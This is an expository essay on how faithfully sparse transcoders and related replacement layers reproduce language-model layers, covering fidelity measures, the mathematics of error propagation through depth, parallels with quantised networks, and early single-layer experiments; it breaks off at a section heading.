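# The Faithfulness of Replacement Layers Trained on a Network's Own Activations

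## What replacement layers are and the three things faithfulness can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, step by step, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Many parts of a network are too complex to interpret directly, so researchers often freeze the network and train a simpler module to reproduce one layer's output from the same input. This module is called a replacement layer, and the best-known kind is the sparse transcoder. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the sparse transcoder to trace how language models made by Anthropic complete an acronym and add two numbers.

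An explanation obtained this way describes the replacement layer, and it holds for the original network only as far as the two match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises this caveat about this kind of work. Researchers have used the word "faithful" for three kinds of match: the replacement gives nearly the same output as the original layer, it leaves the whole model's predictions nearly unchanged, or it computes its output by the same steps as the original layer.

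### The MLP layer

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one long vector of numbers for each token position. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of one block of the network as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}, \text{earlier positions})$$

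$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately by passing its vector through a layer of neurons. Both add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so this vector, called the residual stream, is a running total of the contributions of all earlier layers. Later layers take their input from this total, which includes any error in an earlier layer's output.

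Understanding an MLP layer neuron by neuron is difficult because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which one number h equals f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1 and are rarely both 1. A positive h signals f₁, a negative h signals f₂, and the code fails only when both are 1. The single dimension h therefore responds to two unrelated features.

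Researchers disagree about how polysemantic real neurons are. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran an automated test of whether a unit responds to a single concept. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably worse across the wider range of activations. Whatever its extent, polysemanticity is why researchers started looking for units other than neurons.

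### Transcoders and their relatives

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a wider layer in which only a few units are active on any input. The literature calls these units features. For an input x, Dunefsky and colleagues define the feature activations z and the transcoder's output T as

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

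where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly a given input activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The number of features is usually far greater than the dimension of x. Training minimises

$$L(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - T(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

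The squared error trains the transcoder to match the original layer's output. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the feature activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ weights this penalty, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of the layer's output. The original MLP layer was trained without this penalty, which is one reason to suspect that the transcoder might compute the same outputs in a different way.

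What do researchers gain? Mostly, connections between layers become simple. Take a feature i in an earlier transcoder and a feature j in a later one. Leaving aside paths through attention, the contribution of i to j at the same token position is

$$z_i(x)\,\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

where d_i is the decoder vector of i and e_j the encoder vector of j. Only the activation z_i depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection for all inputs together. The original MLP layer offers nothing comparable, because the effect of a small change in its input varies from one input to the next. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt can show that this feature switches on some later feature, but it leaves open whether English surnames would do the same, or whether there are prompts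 where the Polish feature is active and the later one stays off.

Three relatives of the transcoder come up throughout the literature.

A skip transcoder adds a linear function of the input, W_skip x, to the transcoder's output, so that the sparse features don't have to use capacity on the linear part of the layer's behaviour. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduced the skip transcoder and also replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

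A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a set of transcoders, one for each MLP layer, whose features write to the outputs of their own layer and of all later MLP layers. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where a^{ℓ'} holds the activations of the features at layer ℓ'. The training loss adds up the squared errors of all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. If every decoder matrix except those from a layer to itself is zero, the result is a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which is why *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) treats the PLT as a degenerate case of the CLT.

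A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same architecture as a transcoder, but it is trained to reconstruct the activation vector it receives rather than to predict a layer's output from that layer's input.

That change of target introduced a worry that SAEs had not raised. An SAE models a representation. Its features are directions for describing what a vector contains, and if they are intelligible and add up to the vector, the description is sound, even if it is clumsy for following the computation. A transcoder models a computation, so it can have intelligible features and a small error on its training data and still produce the output by a mechanism that the original layer does not have. Olah (2025) makes this point in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, and says that he, like many researchers at the time, underrated the change.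 He asks readers to treat the note as preliminary, but this point is conceptual and does not depend on his experiments (a toy model in which a transcoder memorises a data point that the original function treats like any other).

### Local fidelity

Local fidelity is how closely a replacement layer's output matches the original layer's output on the same input. The vector difference between the two is the reconstruction error, and the standard summary of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

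$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - T(x) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

Here y is the original output and ȳ is its average over the data. An FVU of 0 means a perfect copy. A module that always returns the average has an FVU of 1, and a bad replacement can score above 1.

FVU is hard to interpret without a measure of sparsity, because using more active features generally reduces the error. The usual measure is L0, the average number of features active at one token position. Ameisen and colleagues report both for their largest CLTs. On an 18-layer research model, a CLT with 10 million features had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. L0 values aren't directly comparable across designs, because an active CLT feature can write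 to many layers while an active PLT feature writes to only one.

### Behavioural fidelity

Behavioural fidelity is how well the whole model's predictions survive when the replacement takes the layer's place. Researchers measure it in three main ways.

Added cross-entropy loss is the simplest. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Subtracting the original model's loss from the altered model's gives the damage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' predictions directly, whatever the text goes on to say:

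$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{t} p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

with p(t) the original model's probability for token t and q(t) the altered model's. Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which both models rank the same token first.

These measures can disagree. Suppose the original model gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The top word is the same, so agreement is perfect, but the KL divergence is about 0.10 (using natural logarithms). The change in loss depends on which word comes next. Loss rises by 0.34 if it is the most likely word and falls by 0.69 if it is the second most likely. Over a long text these rises and falls partly cancel, so added loss can look small even when many predictions have changed. KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot cancel in this way.

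A small increase in loss can also correspond to a large reduction in training compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model with a loss of 2.71. An altered version of the model had a loss of 2.84, which the original had reached after using only about 27% of its training compute.

Agreement rates also need care because they depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial ones. The same replacement would have a higher agreement rate on easier tokens.

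Local fidelity does not guarantee behavioural fidelity, because FVU counts error in every direction of the output equally, while errors in some directions may affect the rest of the network far more than errors in others. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer and passed the result through a trained linear map. This crude replacement had a much higher FVU than transcoders but a lower KL divergence. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, since the linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence. Even so, it shows that a replacement can preserve the model's behaviour better despite copying the layer less accurately.

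### Mechanistic faithfulness

A replacement layer is mechanistically faithful if it computes its output by the same steps as the original layer. Olah uses sorting algorithms to introduce the problem.

Two programs can sort a list of single digits in different ways. The swapping program exchanges neighbouring digits that are in the wrong order until the list is sorted. The bin program puts each digit into the matching one of ten bins, labelled 0 to 9, and then empties the bins from left to right. Given 3, 1, 2, both return 1, 2, 3, and they agree on every other list of digits. The bin program is therefore a perfect local copy of the swapping program. Behavioural fidelity is also perfect, because replacing the swapping program with the bin program in any larger piece of software that sorts digits would leave the software's results unchanged.

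Yet someone who studied the bin program to learn how the swapping program works would falsely believe that the swapping program uses bins. They would also make wrong predictions when the data changed. For example, they would expect the swapping program to fail on a list containing 12, because the bin program has no bin for that number, but the swapping program would sort the list correctly.

Perfect scores on the first two kinds of fidelity thus don't establish that a replacement layer uses the same mechanism as the original network. Ameisen and colleagues concede this about their own method, writing that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function and might then fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient.

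Olah himself replies that layer-by-layer training limits how far a transcoder's mechanism can stray from the original's, because the transcoder has to match the original after every layer with only one nonlinear step of its own in between. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the whole contents of memory after each operation would probably have to be the same program. The limit is looser for a CLT, because its features can write straight to much later layers and skip whatever happens in between. Ameisen and colleagues show this on a prompt that asks for the country of Copenhagen by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. The per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activate one another, while the CLT represented the whole chain with features at layer 1. If the original model really does build up the signal in stages, the CLT's shorter account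 is easier to read but gets the steps wrong.

Mechanistic faithfulness is harder to measure than the other two kinds, and there is no agreed score for it. Ameisen and colleagues define it by how similarly the two models respond downstream when the same change is made to some of their internal activations. Shi and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an account must predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to, both inside the network and at its output. Their scale of claims places preserving behaviour under substitution two levels below mechanistic faithfulness.

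Another approach looks at derivatives. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of partial derivatives

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

whose entries say how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Two functions can agree on every data point and differ here. If the only inputs in the data are 0 and 1, then y = x and y = x² are indistinguishable by their outputs, but the slope of y = x is 1 at both points, and the slope of y = x² is 0 at one and 2 at the other.

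Olah gives a reason to expect the Jacobian to reflect mechanism. Weights are a poor basis for comparison because reordering the neurons, or scaling up a neuron's input weights and scaling down its output weights to match, changes the weights without changing what the layer does. Neither change affects the Jacobian. For a layer of ReLU neurons, the Jacobian is a sum with one term per active neuron, and each term is the product of that neuron's output and input weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare two Jacobians with a score called Jacobian alignment. They treat each matrix as a long vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two, so 1 means the same pattern of sensitivities and 0 means no overlap. The score measures responses to small changes around inputs in the data, but not to large ones.

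### Three ways to substitute

Behavioural fidelity also depends on how many layers the researcher replaces and what input the replacements receive. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three protocols. The single-layer protocol replaces only one MLP layer. The clean-input protocol replaces every MLP layer but feeds each replacement the original model's activations at that point. The error-propagating protocol also replaces every MLP layer, but feeds each replacement the residual stream as changed by the earlier replacements.

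A model with two MLP layers, no attention and a residual stream of a single number shows the difference. Let the stream start at 1. The original layers compute MLP₁(x) = 2x and MLP₂(x) = x². The stream goes from 1 to 1 + 2 = 3, and then to 3 + 9 = 12. Now let each replacement overshoot its layer by 0.1 on every input: T₁(x) = 2x + 0.1 and T₂(x) = x² + 0.1.

| Protocol | First layer and its input | Second layer and its input | Final value |
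|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | MLP₁ at 1 | MLP₂ at 3 | 12 |
| Single-layer (first replaced) | T₁ at 1 | MLP₂ at 3.1 | 12.71 |
| Single-layer (second replaced) | MLP₁ at 1 | T₂ at 3 | 12.1 |
| Clean-input | T₁ at 1 | T₂ at 3 | 12.2 |
| Error-propagating | T₁ at 1 | T₂ at 3.1 | 12.81 |

With clean inputs, the damage is the sum of the two local errors, 0.2. With error propagation it is 0.81, about four times as much, because squaring enlarges the error from the layer below. Most of this enlargement already appears when only the first layer is replaced, so the single-layer protocol captures how later layers respond to one error, but not how several replacements act together.

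The example favors the replacements by assuming that T₂ is off by the same 0.1 at every input. A real transcoder is trained only on activations from the original model, so its error may be larger at 3.1 than at 3. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their full replacement model, which follows the error-propagating protocol, runs the CLT on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. When they study single prompts, they avoid this problem by adding each layer's reconstruction error back in as a separate error node in the graph of the computation.

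Bushnaq and colleagues observe that a replacement that copied each MLP layer's computation exactly would get the same score under all three protocols. A large gap between the scores is therefore a warning sign about the replacement, even if one of them is good.

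## How local errors travel through a network: the mathematics

In the two-layer example, each replacement was off by only 0.1, but the final deviation under the error-propagating protocol was 0.81. This follows from an equation that holds for a network of any size.

### Three parts of a deviation

Write h_ℓ for the residual stream of the original model after layer ℓ, and ĥ_ℓ for the stream of a model in which replacements g_ℓ stand in for the layers f_ℓ:

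$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = \hat h_{\ell-1} + g_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})$$

Both streams start from the same vector, so ĥ₀ = h₀. The reconstruction error at input x is e_ℓ(x) = g_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x), whether or not x occurred in training. An unreplaced attention layer fits the same scheme with e_ℓ = 0, if h_ℓ contains the vectors at all token positions.

Let δ_ℓ = ĥ_ℓ − h_ℓ be the deviation after layer ℓ. Subtracting one equation from the other, then adding and subtracting f_ℓ(ĥ_{ℓ−1}), gives

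$$\delta_\ell = \underbrace{\delta_{\ell-1}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{f_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})}_{\text{response}} + \underbrace{e_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})}_{\text{fresh error}}$$

This is exact. In the two-layer example, the second layer inherits a deviation of 0.1. The original layer would square 3.1 instead of 3, which adds 0.61. The replacement's own error adds another 0.1, so the total deviation is 0.1 + 0.61 + 0.1 = 0.81.

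Researchers usually report FVU, which measures e_ℓ at inputs taken from the original model. The fresh error in the recursion is e_ℓ at the altered input ĥ_{ℓ−1}, which the replacement was not fitted to. The earlier pair f(x) = x and g(x) = x² agree at the training inputs 0 and 1. If a previous layer moves the input from 1 to 1.1, g returns 1.21 where f would return 1.1, so the fresh error is 0.11, which is larger than the deviation of 0.1 that caused it.

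For a small deviation, the Jacobians of the two layers determine the change in the error:

$$e_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) \approx e_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + (J_{g_\ell} - J_{f_\ell})\,\delta_{\ell-1}$$

The change can be positive or negative, and it is small if the replacement has nearly the same Jacobian as the original. But training a transcoder to match outputs constrains its Jacobian only indirectly. In a related criticism, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that fitted replacements in general have a different functional form from the original, so their behaviour on one distribution of inputs is a poor guide to the network's behaviour on another.

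In a TopK transcoder, a tiny change in the input can also replace one of the k largest features with another. The output then jumps by the difference between their contributions, and a Jacobian cannot describe that jump. In a cross-layer transcoder, the output at layer ℓ also depends on the inputs to all earlier layers, so an early deviation can change the fresh error through more paths.

### Which parts each protocol measures

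Under the clean-input protocol every replacement receives h_{ℓ−1}. If attention also runs on the original activations, the response disappears and the fresh errors return to the values measured on the original model's data. What remains is a plain sum:

$$\delta_L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} e_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The three protocols differ in which parts of the recursion they keep:

| Protocol | Response to inherited deviation | Fresh errors |
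|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | From the original later layers | One, at its original input |
| Clean-input | None | One per replaced layer, at original inputs |
| Error-propagating | From every later layer | One per replaced layer, at altered inputs |

A set of transcoders could therefore do well under the single-layer and clean-input protocols and still fail when they all run together.

### The worst case and the first-order approximation

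How large can the final deviation get? A layer has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than K times r. If the original layer ℓ has constant K_ℓ and its fresh error is never longer than ε_ℓ, the recursion gives

$$\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert \le (1+K_\ell)\,\lVert\delta_{\ell-1}\rVert + \varepsilon_\ell$$

and applying this layer by layer gives

$$\lVert\delta_L\rVert \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \varepsilon_\ell \prod_{m=\ell+1}^{L}(1+K_m)$$

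An error in the first layer is multiplied by the most factors, so it can grow the most. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves a bound with the same product for quantised networks, whose weights engineers have rounded to save memory. In that bound, the local errors are those at each layer's original inputs, and K is the Lipschitz constant of the quantised layer rather than the original. This is convenient because researchers measure those errors. The bound doesn't carry over to TopK transcoders because their outputs can jump, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant.

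The bound is usually far too pessimistic. With 24 layers, ε = 1 and K = 0.5, it allows a deviation of about 33,700. It also can't fall below the sum of the ε_ℓ, because every factor is at least 1. Because norms discard direction, the bound ignores the possibility that a layer's response cancels part of the deviation from earlier layers.

The first-order approximation keeps direction. For a small deviation, the original layer's response is roughly its Jacobian times the deviation, so

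$$\delta_L \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (I+J_{f_L})\cdots(I+J_{f_{\ell+1}})\; e_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})$$

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual stream carrying the deviation forward unchanged. In the two-layer example, the slope of x² at 3 is 6. The approximation therefore gives (1 + 6) × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, close to the exact 0.81.

There is a catch in this formula, since its fresh errors themselves depend on the deviation. Substituting the earlier expression for them gives

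$$\delta_\ell \approx (I + J_{g_\ell})\,\delta_{\ell-1} + e_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

When every layer is replaced by a transcoder, the errors measured on original inputs travel through the Jacobians of the replacements, whereas under the single-layer protocol they travel through the Jacobians of the original layers. If a transcoder reproduces a layer's outputs well but its sensitivities badly, single-layer results will poorly predict what happens when every layer is a transcoder. The Jacobian therefore matters in practice even to someone who cares only about the model's predictions.

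### Twenty-four layers with one unit of error each

Suppose that each of 24 layers adds an error of length 1, and that every later layer multiplies the length of any deviation it inherits by the same gain γ. If all errors point the same way when they reach the end, their lengths add. If they are independent with mean zero, their squared lengths add on average:

$$\text{aligned: } \sum_{k=0}^{23}\gamma^k \qquad\qquad \text{independent: } \sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{23}\gamma^{2k}}$$

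| Gain per layer | Aligned errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 1.1 | 88.5 | 21.4 |

The local errors are identical in all six cases, yet the largest total error is almost 40 times the smallest. A modest change in gain affects the total about as much as whether the errors are aligned or independent.

The gain also determines which layers matter most. At a gain of 1.1, an error from the first layer grows to about nine times its original length, and the first seven layers supply 54% of the aligned total. At 0.9, the first layer's error shrinks to 9% of its original length, and the last seven layers supply 57%. An FVU averaged over all layers doesn't show where the errors occur, so two sets of transcoders with the same average could do very different damage if one had its worst errors early and the other had them late.

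In a real network, the gain varies with the layer, the input and the direction of the deviation. Errors can also partly cancel one another, so the total can be smaller than it would be if the errors were independent.

### From the deviation to the predictions

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by a matrix that gives one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, analyse how errors in the stream affect these probabilities. If the scores change by Δz, the KL divergence from the original prediction p to the altered prediction p̂ is

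$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p) = \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[e^{\Delta z}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\Delta z] \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{p}(\Delta z)$$

where the averages and the variance weight each token by its original probability. The equality is exact, and the approximation holds for small changes. A small deviation changes the scores in proportion to its length, so the KL divergence grows with the square of that length.

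We can check this rule on the earlier three-word prediction, whose probabilities moved from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Half the variance of the score changes is 0.083, and the exact KL divergence is 0.097. Halving all three score changes reduces the exact divergence to 0.023, slightly less than a quarter of its original value. For very large changes the rule no longer holds, and the divergence grows roughly in proportion to the deviation.

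The KL divergence scales with the square of the total error, so the combined loss depends on how the errors of separate layers are related. Let a_ℓ be the error that layer ℓ introduces, after it has travelled to the end of the network. The square of the sum a₁ + … + a_L contains the square of each term and the cross terms between them. If the errors are independent, the cross terms average to zero and the KL divergences add. For example, if 24 layers would each cause a KL divergence of 0.001 alone, together they cause about 0.024. If the errors are identical, the total error is 24 times that of one layer and the KL divergence is 576 times as large, or 0.576.

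This suggests comparing, for real transcoders, the sum of the losses from replacing each layer alone with the loss from replacing all of them together. If the full replacement has a much higher loss, then the errors are aligned, or they grew on altered inputs, or both. The comparison can't separate these causes, but a gap this large shows that the single-layer results were too optimistic.

### Direction and normalisation

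The variance formula also explains why errors of equal length can have very different effects. Raising every score by the same amount has no effect, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Small changes to the scores of a few very improbable tokens have almost no effect. An error that raises the score of the second most likely token relative to that of the first can change the prediction.

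Chen and colleagues put numbers on the difference between a random direction and a damaging one. They compared Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 64 transformer blocks, with a copy whose block weights they had rounded to 4 bits. On average, the rounding rotated the final vector by about 12.5°. A token's score depends on the angle between this vector and the token's own weight vector, and that angle changed by only 0.16° on average, about 79 times less. High-dimensional geometry accounts for most of this. In d dimensions, a rotation by a small angle α in a random direction changes the angle to any fixed vector by about

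$$\alpha\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(d-1)}}$$

on average, which for this model predicts a reduction by a factor of about 90. A rotation of the same size aimed straight at one token's vector would change the angle by the full 12.5°.

Rounding errors are unlikely to point consistently in any particular direction, but a transcoder's errors might. A transcoder can miss an entire feature, and the missing contribution then points in the direction that feature wrote to. Only experiments on the error itself can establish whether most transcoder errors are of this kind.

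Normalisation works in the replacement's favour in some places and against it in others. Transformers usually rescale the stream to a standard length before a layer processes it. In a common version, the normalised vector is n(h) = √d h/‖h‖, and a small deviation δ changes it by

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(\delta - \delta_{\parallel}\right)$$

where δ_∥ is the part of δ that points along h. Normalisation therefore removes that part completely, and it shrinks the rest as the stream gets longer. If the stream has length 10, a perpendicular deviation of length 1 rotates it by 5.7°. If the stream has grown to length 40, the same deviation rotates it by only 1.4°. In a short stream, on the other hand, even a small deviation matters.

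Both effects appear in the quantised Qwen3-32B. Completely removing the change of length helped little, because rotation accounted for 89% to 99% of the squared relative deviation, depending on depth. The growth of the stream helped more. Chen and colleagues measure the deviation relative to the stream's length, and on general web text the stream's growth offset 18% of the error that the blocks added. On worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the stream was shorter in the later blocks and the relative deviation grew faster there. When they rescaled the blocks' outputs to the same relative strength as on web text, the final squared relative deviation fell from 0.121 to 0.062. The same copy of a network can therefore have a higher gain on one kind of text than on another.

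### Why small unexplained errors ruin guarantees

Averages are enough to describe how a replacement usually behaves, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case, where the unexplained part of a network matters far more. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with models much simpler than a language model.

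Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single attention head and no MLP layer, and average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this description of the mechanism to write proofs that the models reach at least a certain accuracy. A better understanding of a model should allow a proof to check fewer inputs.

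Checking every input proved the full 99.92% accuracy but took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that treated the model's main pathways separately took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3%. Shorter proofs, which relied more on the mechanistic description, took about 2²¹ operations and guaranteed around 60% to 70%. Some variants that used only a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts, guaranteed about three correct answers in a million.

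The models were just as accurate throughout. The guarantees collapsed because the description left small, noise-like residues in the weights. These residues had little effect in practice, and deleting the effect of a number's position on attention left average accuracy at 99.93%. But a short proof doesn't compute what the residues do on each input, so it has to allow for them taking the most harmful values and combining across components in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless errors" and consider it a key obstacle to compact proofs. They also found suggestive evidence that more faithful descriptions allow a better trade-off between proof length and guaranteed accuracy.

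Their models have one layer, so the errors compound across the components of that layer rather than through depth. A deeper model would add the product of factors from the worst-case bound. I see no way to avoid this for transcoders unless researchers learn something about the structure of the error, so a low FVU alone won't guarantee much about a model with dozens of replaced layers.

### A measured parallel: quantised networks

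The best measurements of error growth so far come from work on quantisation. Each quantised layer is an imperfect copy of the original, so the same recursion applies, with rounding as the source of new error.

Chen and colleagues set out to explain why similar local errors led to very different total errors in two models. Rounding to 4 bits changed the weight matrices of both Qwen3-32B and an untrained copy with random weights by about 9.5% of their length, but the final deviation was 5.5 times as long in the untrained model.

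In the untrained model, the change in each block's output was almost exactly perpendicular to the deviation already present in the block's input, so their squared lengths added. The total deviation grew in proportion to depth raised to the power 0.80. At a gain of 1, errors of constant size would give a power of 0.5 if they were independent and 1 if they were aligned. The measured power exceeds 0.5 because the changes in block output grew with depth.

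In the trained model, the change in a block's output tended to point against the inherited deviation. This opposition cancelled 63% of the error that the blocks added, measured relative to the length of the stream. To test whether the opposition had a causal effect, Chen and colleagues kept the length of each change in blocks 17 to 48 but turned it perpendicular to the inherited deviation. The final relative deviation nearly tripled, and it rose more than eightfold when they instead reversed the opposing changes.

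Almost all of the cancellation in the recursion comes from the block's response to the inherited deviation. The direct effect of rounding, measured at the original input, had no consistent direction relative to that deviation and contributed less than 0.1% of the cancellation. The result was the same when the change was split the other way, into the original block's response and the fresh error at the altered input. Trained blocks thus partly correct deviations that reach them. This tendency was nearly absent at the start of training and grew stronger in later checkpoints of the OLMo3 and Pythia models.

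The correction can work well on average and still fail at rare positions. Chen and colleagues left out about 0.3% of token positions, where the lengths of the two streams had become very different. Including them lowered the share of added error that the opposition cancelled, averaged across several models and kinds of text, from 50% to 30%. Even at ordinary positions, the most likely token changed in 8% to 13% of cases across three collections of text, though loss rose by only 0.02 to 0.04.

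Gains also differ between models. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) rounded five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to 3 bits. They measured gain as a ratio of squared relative errors, so a gain of 1.1 in length is about 1.21 on their scale if the stream keeps its length. The smaller models persistently amplified errors in their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly left them unchanged or damped them slightly. Inherited error was larger than newly introduced error at every stage of depth. The 0.6-billion model kept 31% of its above-chance performance on test questions and the 14-billion model kept 88%, though the larger models also made smaller local errors.

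Zhou and colleagues also separated the error at the original input from the extra error caused by the altered input. This extra error was comparatively small at most depths, and a recursion that ignored it closely matched the measured total error.

Looped transformers run the same layers several times in a row. *LoopQuant* (2026) reports that conventional 4-bit methods accumulated error on these models, with spikes near the start of each new pass. In one case the deviation was more than 1.2 times as long as the original vector.

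It is uncertain how much of this carries over to transcoders, for two reasons. First, transcoder errors are often larger. FVU is a squared quantity, so an FVU of 0.2 means a typical error of about 45% of the variation in a layer's output. Second, a quantised layer keeps the original neurons with nearly the original weights, so it should respond to a deviation much as the original would, but when transcoders replace every MLP layer, the response comes from the transcoders and the remaining attention layers. Transcoders are not trained to reproduce the original layers' corrections, because their training inputs contain no deviations.

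Engineers who quantise networks can partly correct for accumulated drift by fitting each layer on activations from the already quantised layers before it. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* explains that this builds part of the drift into the fitting target. Researchers could train transcoders in the same way, which would probably reduce the fresh errors on altered inputs. But each transcoder would then learn to compensate for the mistakes of earlier transcoders, which the original layer never did.

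## Experiments that replace one layer

The single-layer protocol is the easiest way to measure the damage a replacement does in a real model. A researcher swaps one MLP layer for a transcoder and records how much the loss rises on a body of text. The other layers are unchanged, so the later ones may partly correct the transcoder's error, as trained blocks do with rounding errors.

An added loss of 0.05 is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers usually compare it with the added loss from an SAE trained on the output of the same MLP layer. This comparison is slightly odd because the SAE doesn't replace the layer. The original MLP layer still runs, and the SAE rewrites its output as a sum of a few features. The SAE's added loss therefore comes only from describing the output sparsely. A transcoder also has to approximate the computation that produced the output, so one would expect it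 to do worse.

### The first comparison with SAEs

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues found the opposite. They trained transcoders and SAEs on three open language models: GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Each had 32 times as many features as its model has dimensions, from 24,576 for GPT-2 small to 65,536 for Pythia-1.4B. They varied the sparsity penalty to plot loss against L0 for each method. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models, and their lead seemed to widen in the larger ones.

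In one comparison, at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the model had a loss of 3.35 with a transcoder of L0 44 in place and 3.36 with an SAE of L0 48. This SAE reconstructed the layer's input rather than its output. Dunefsky and colleagues also inspected 50 random features from each without knowing the source of each feature, and judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's to be interpretable.

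*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test network that makes it easier to see how transcoders can outperform SAEs despite having the harder task. Only K of the N neurons in its MLP layer are active at a time, so every output is a sum of K vectors from a fixed list, and an SAE with N features has enough capacity to represent that list exactly. Transcoders still beat SAEs on every metric, for two values of K and under two other sparsity schemes, with three training runs each. This is probably because a transcoder receives the layer's input, which determines which neurons fire, and can learn the conditions under which each one does. An SAE receives only the output, and if the vectors overlap, it is hard to infer from their sum which ones went into it.

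Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, and they acknowledged that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with other settings. They also trained on only 60 million tokens, while later work used many times more.

The researchers also tested a replacement layer on one narrow task. GPT-2 small completed 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", with different years, where a sensible continuation is a later year. They measured performance as the probability of later years minus the probability of earlier ones. With a transcoder in place of MLP layer 10, the model didn't reach its original performance. A handful of features recovered most of it, far fewer than the number of original neurons needed to do the same. But when the researchers added features one by one, in order of how much their activations varied across the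 prompts, performance dropped sharply at the 24th, which raised the scores of all years about equally. A single poor feature can thus harm one behaviour considerably, though its effect would be hard to see in an average over millions of tokens of web text.

### The opposite result on Gemma 2

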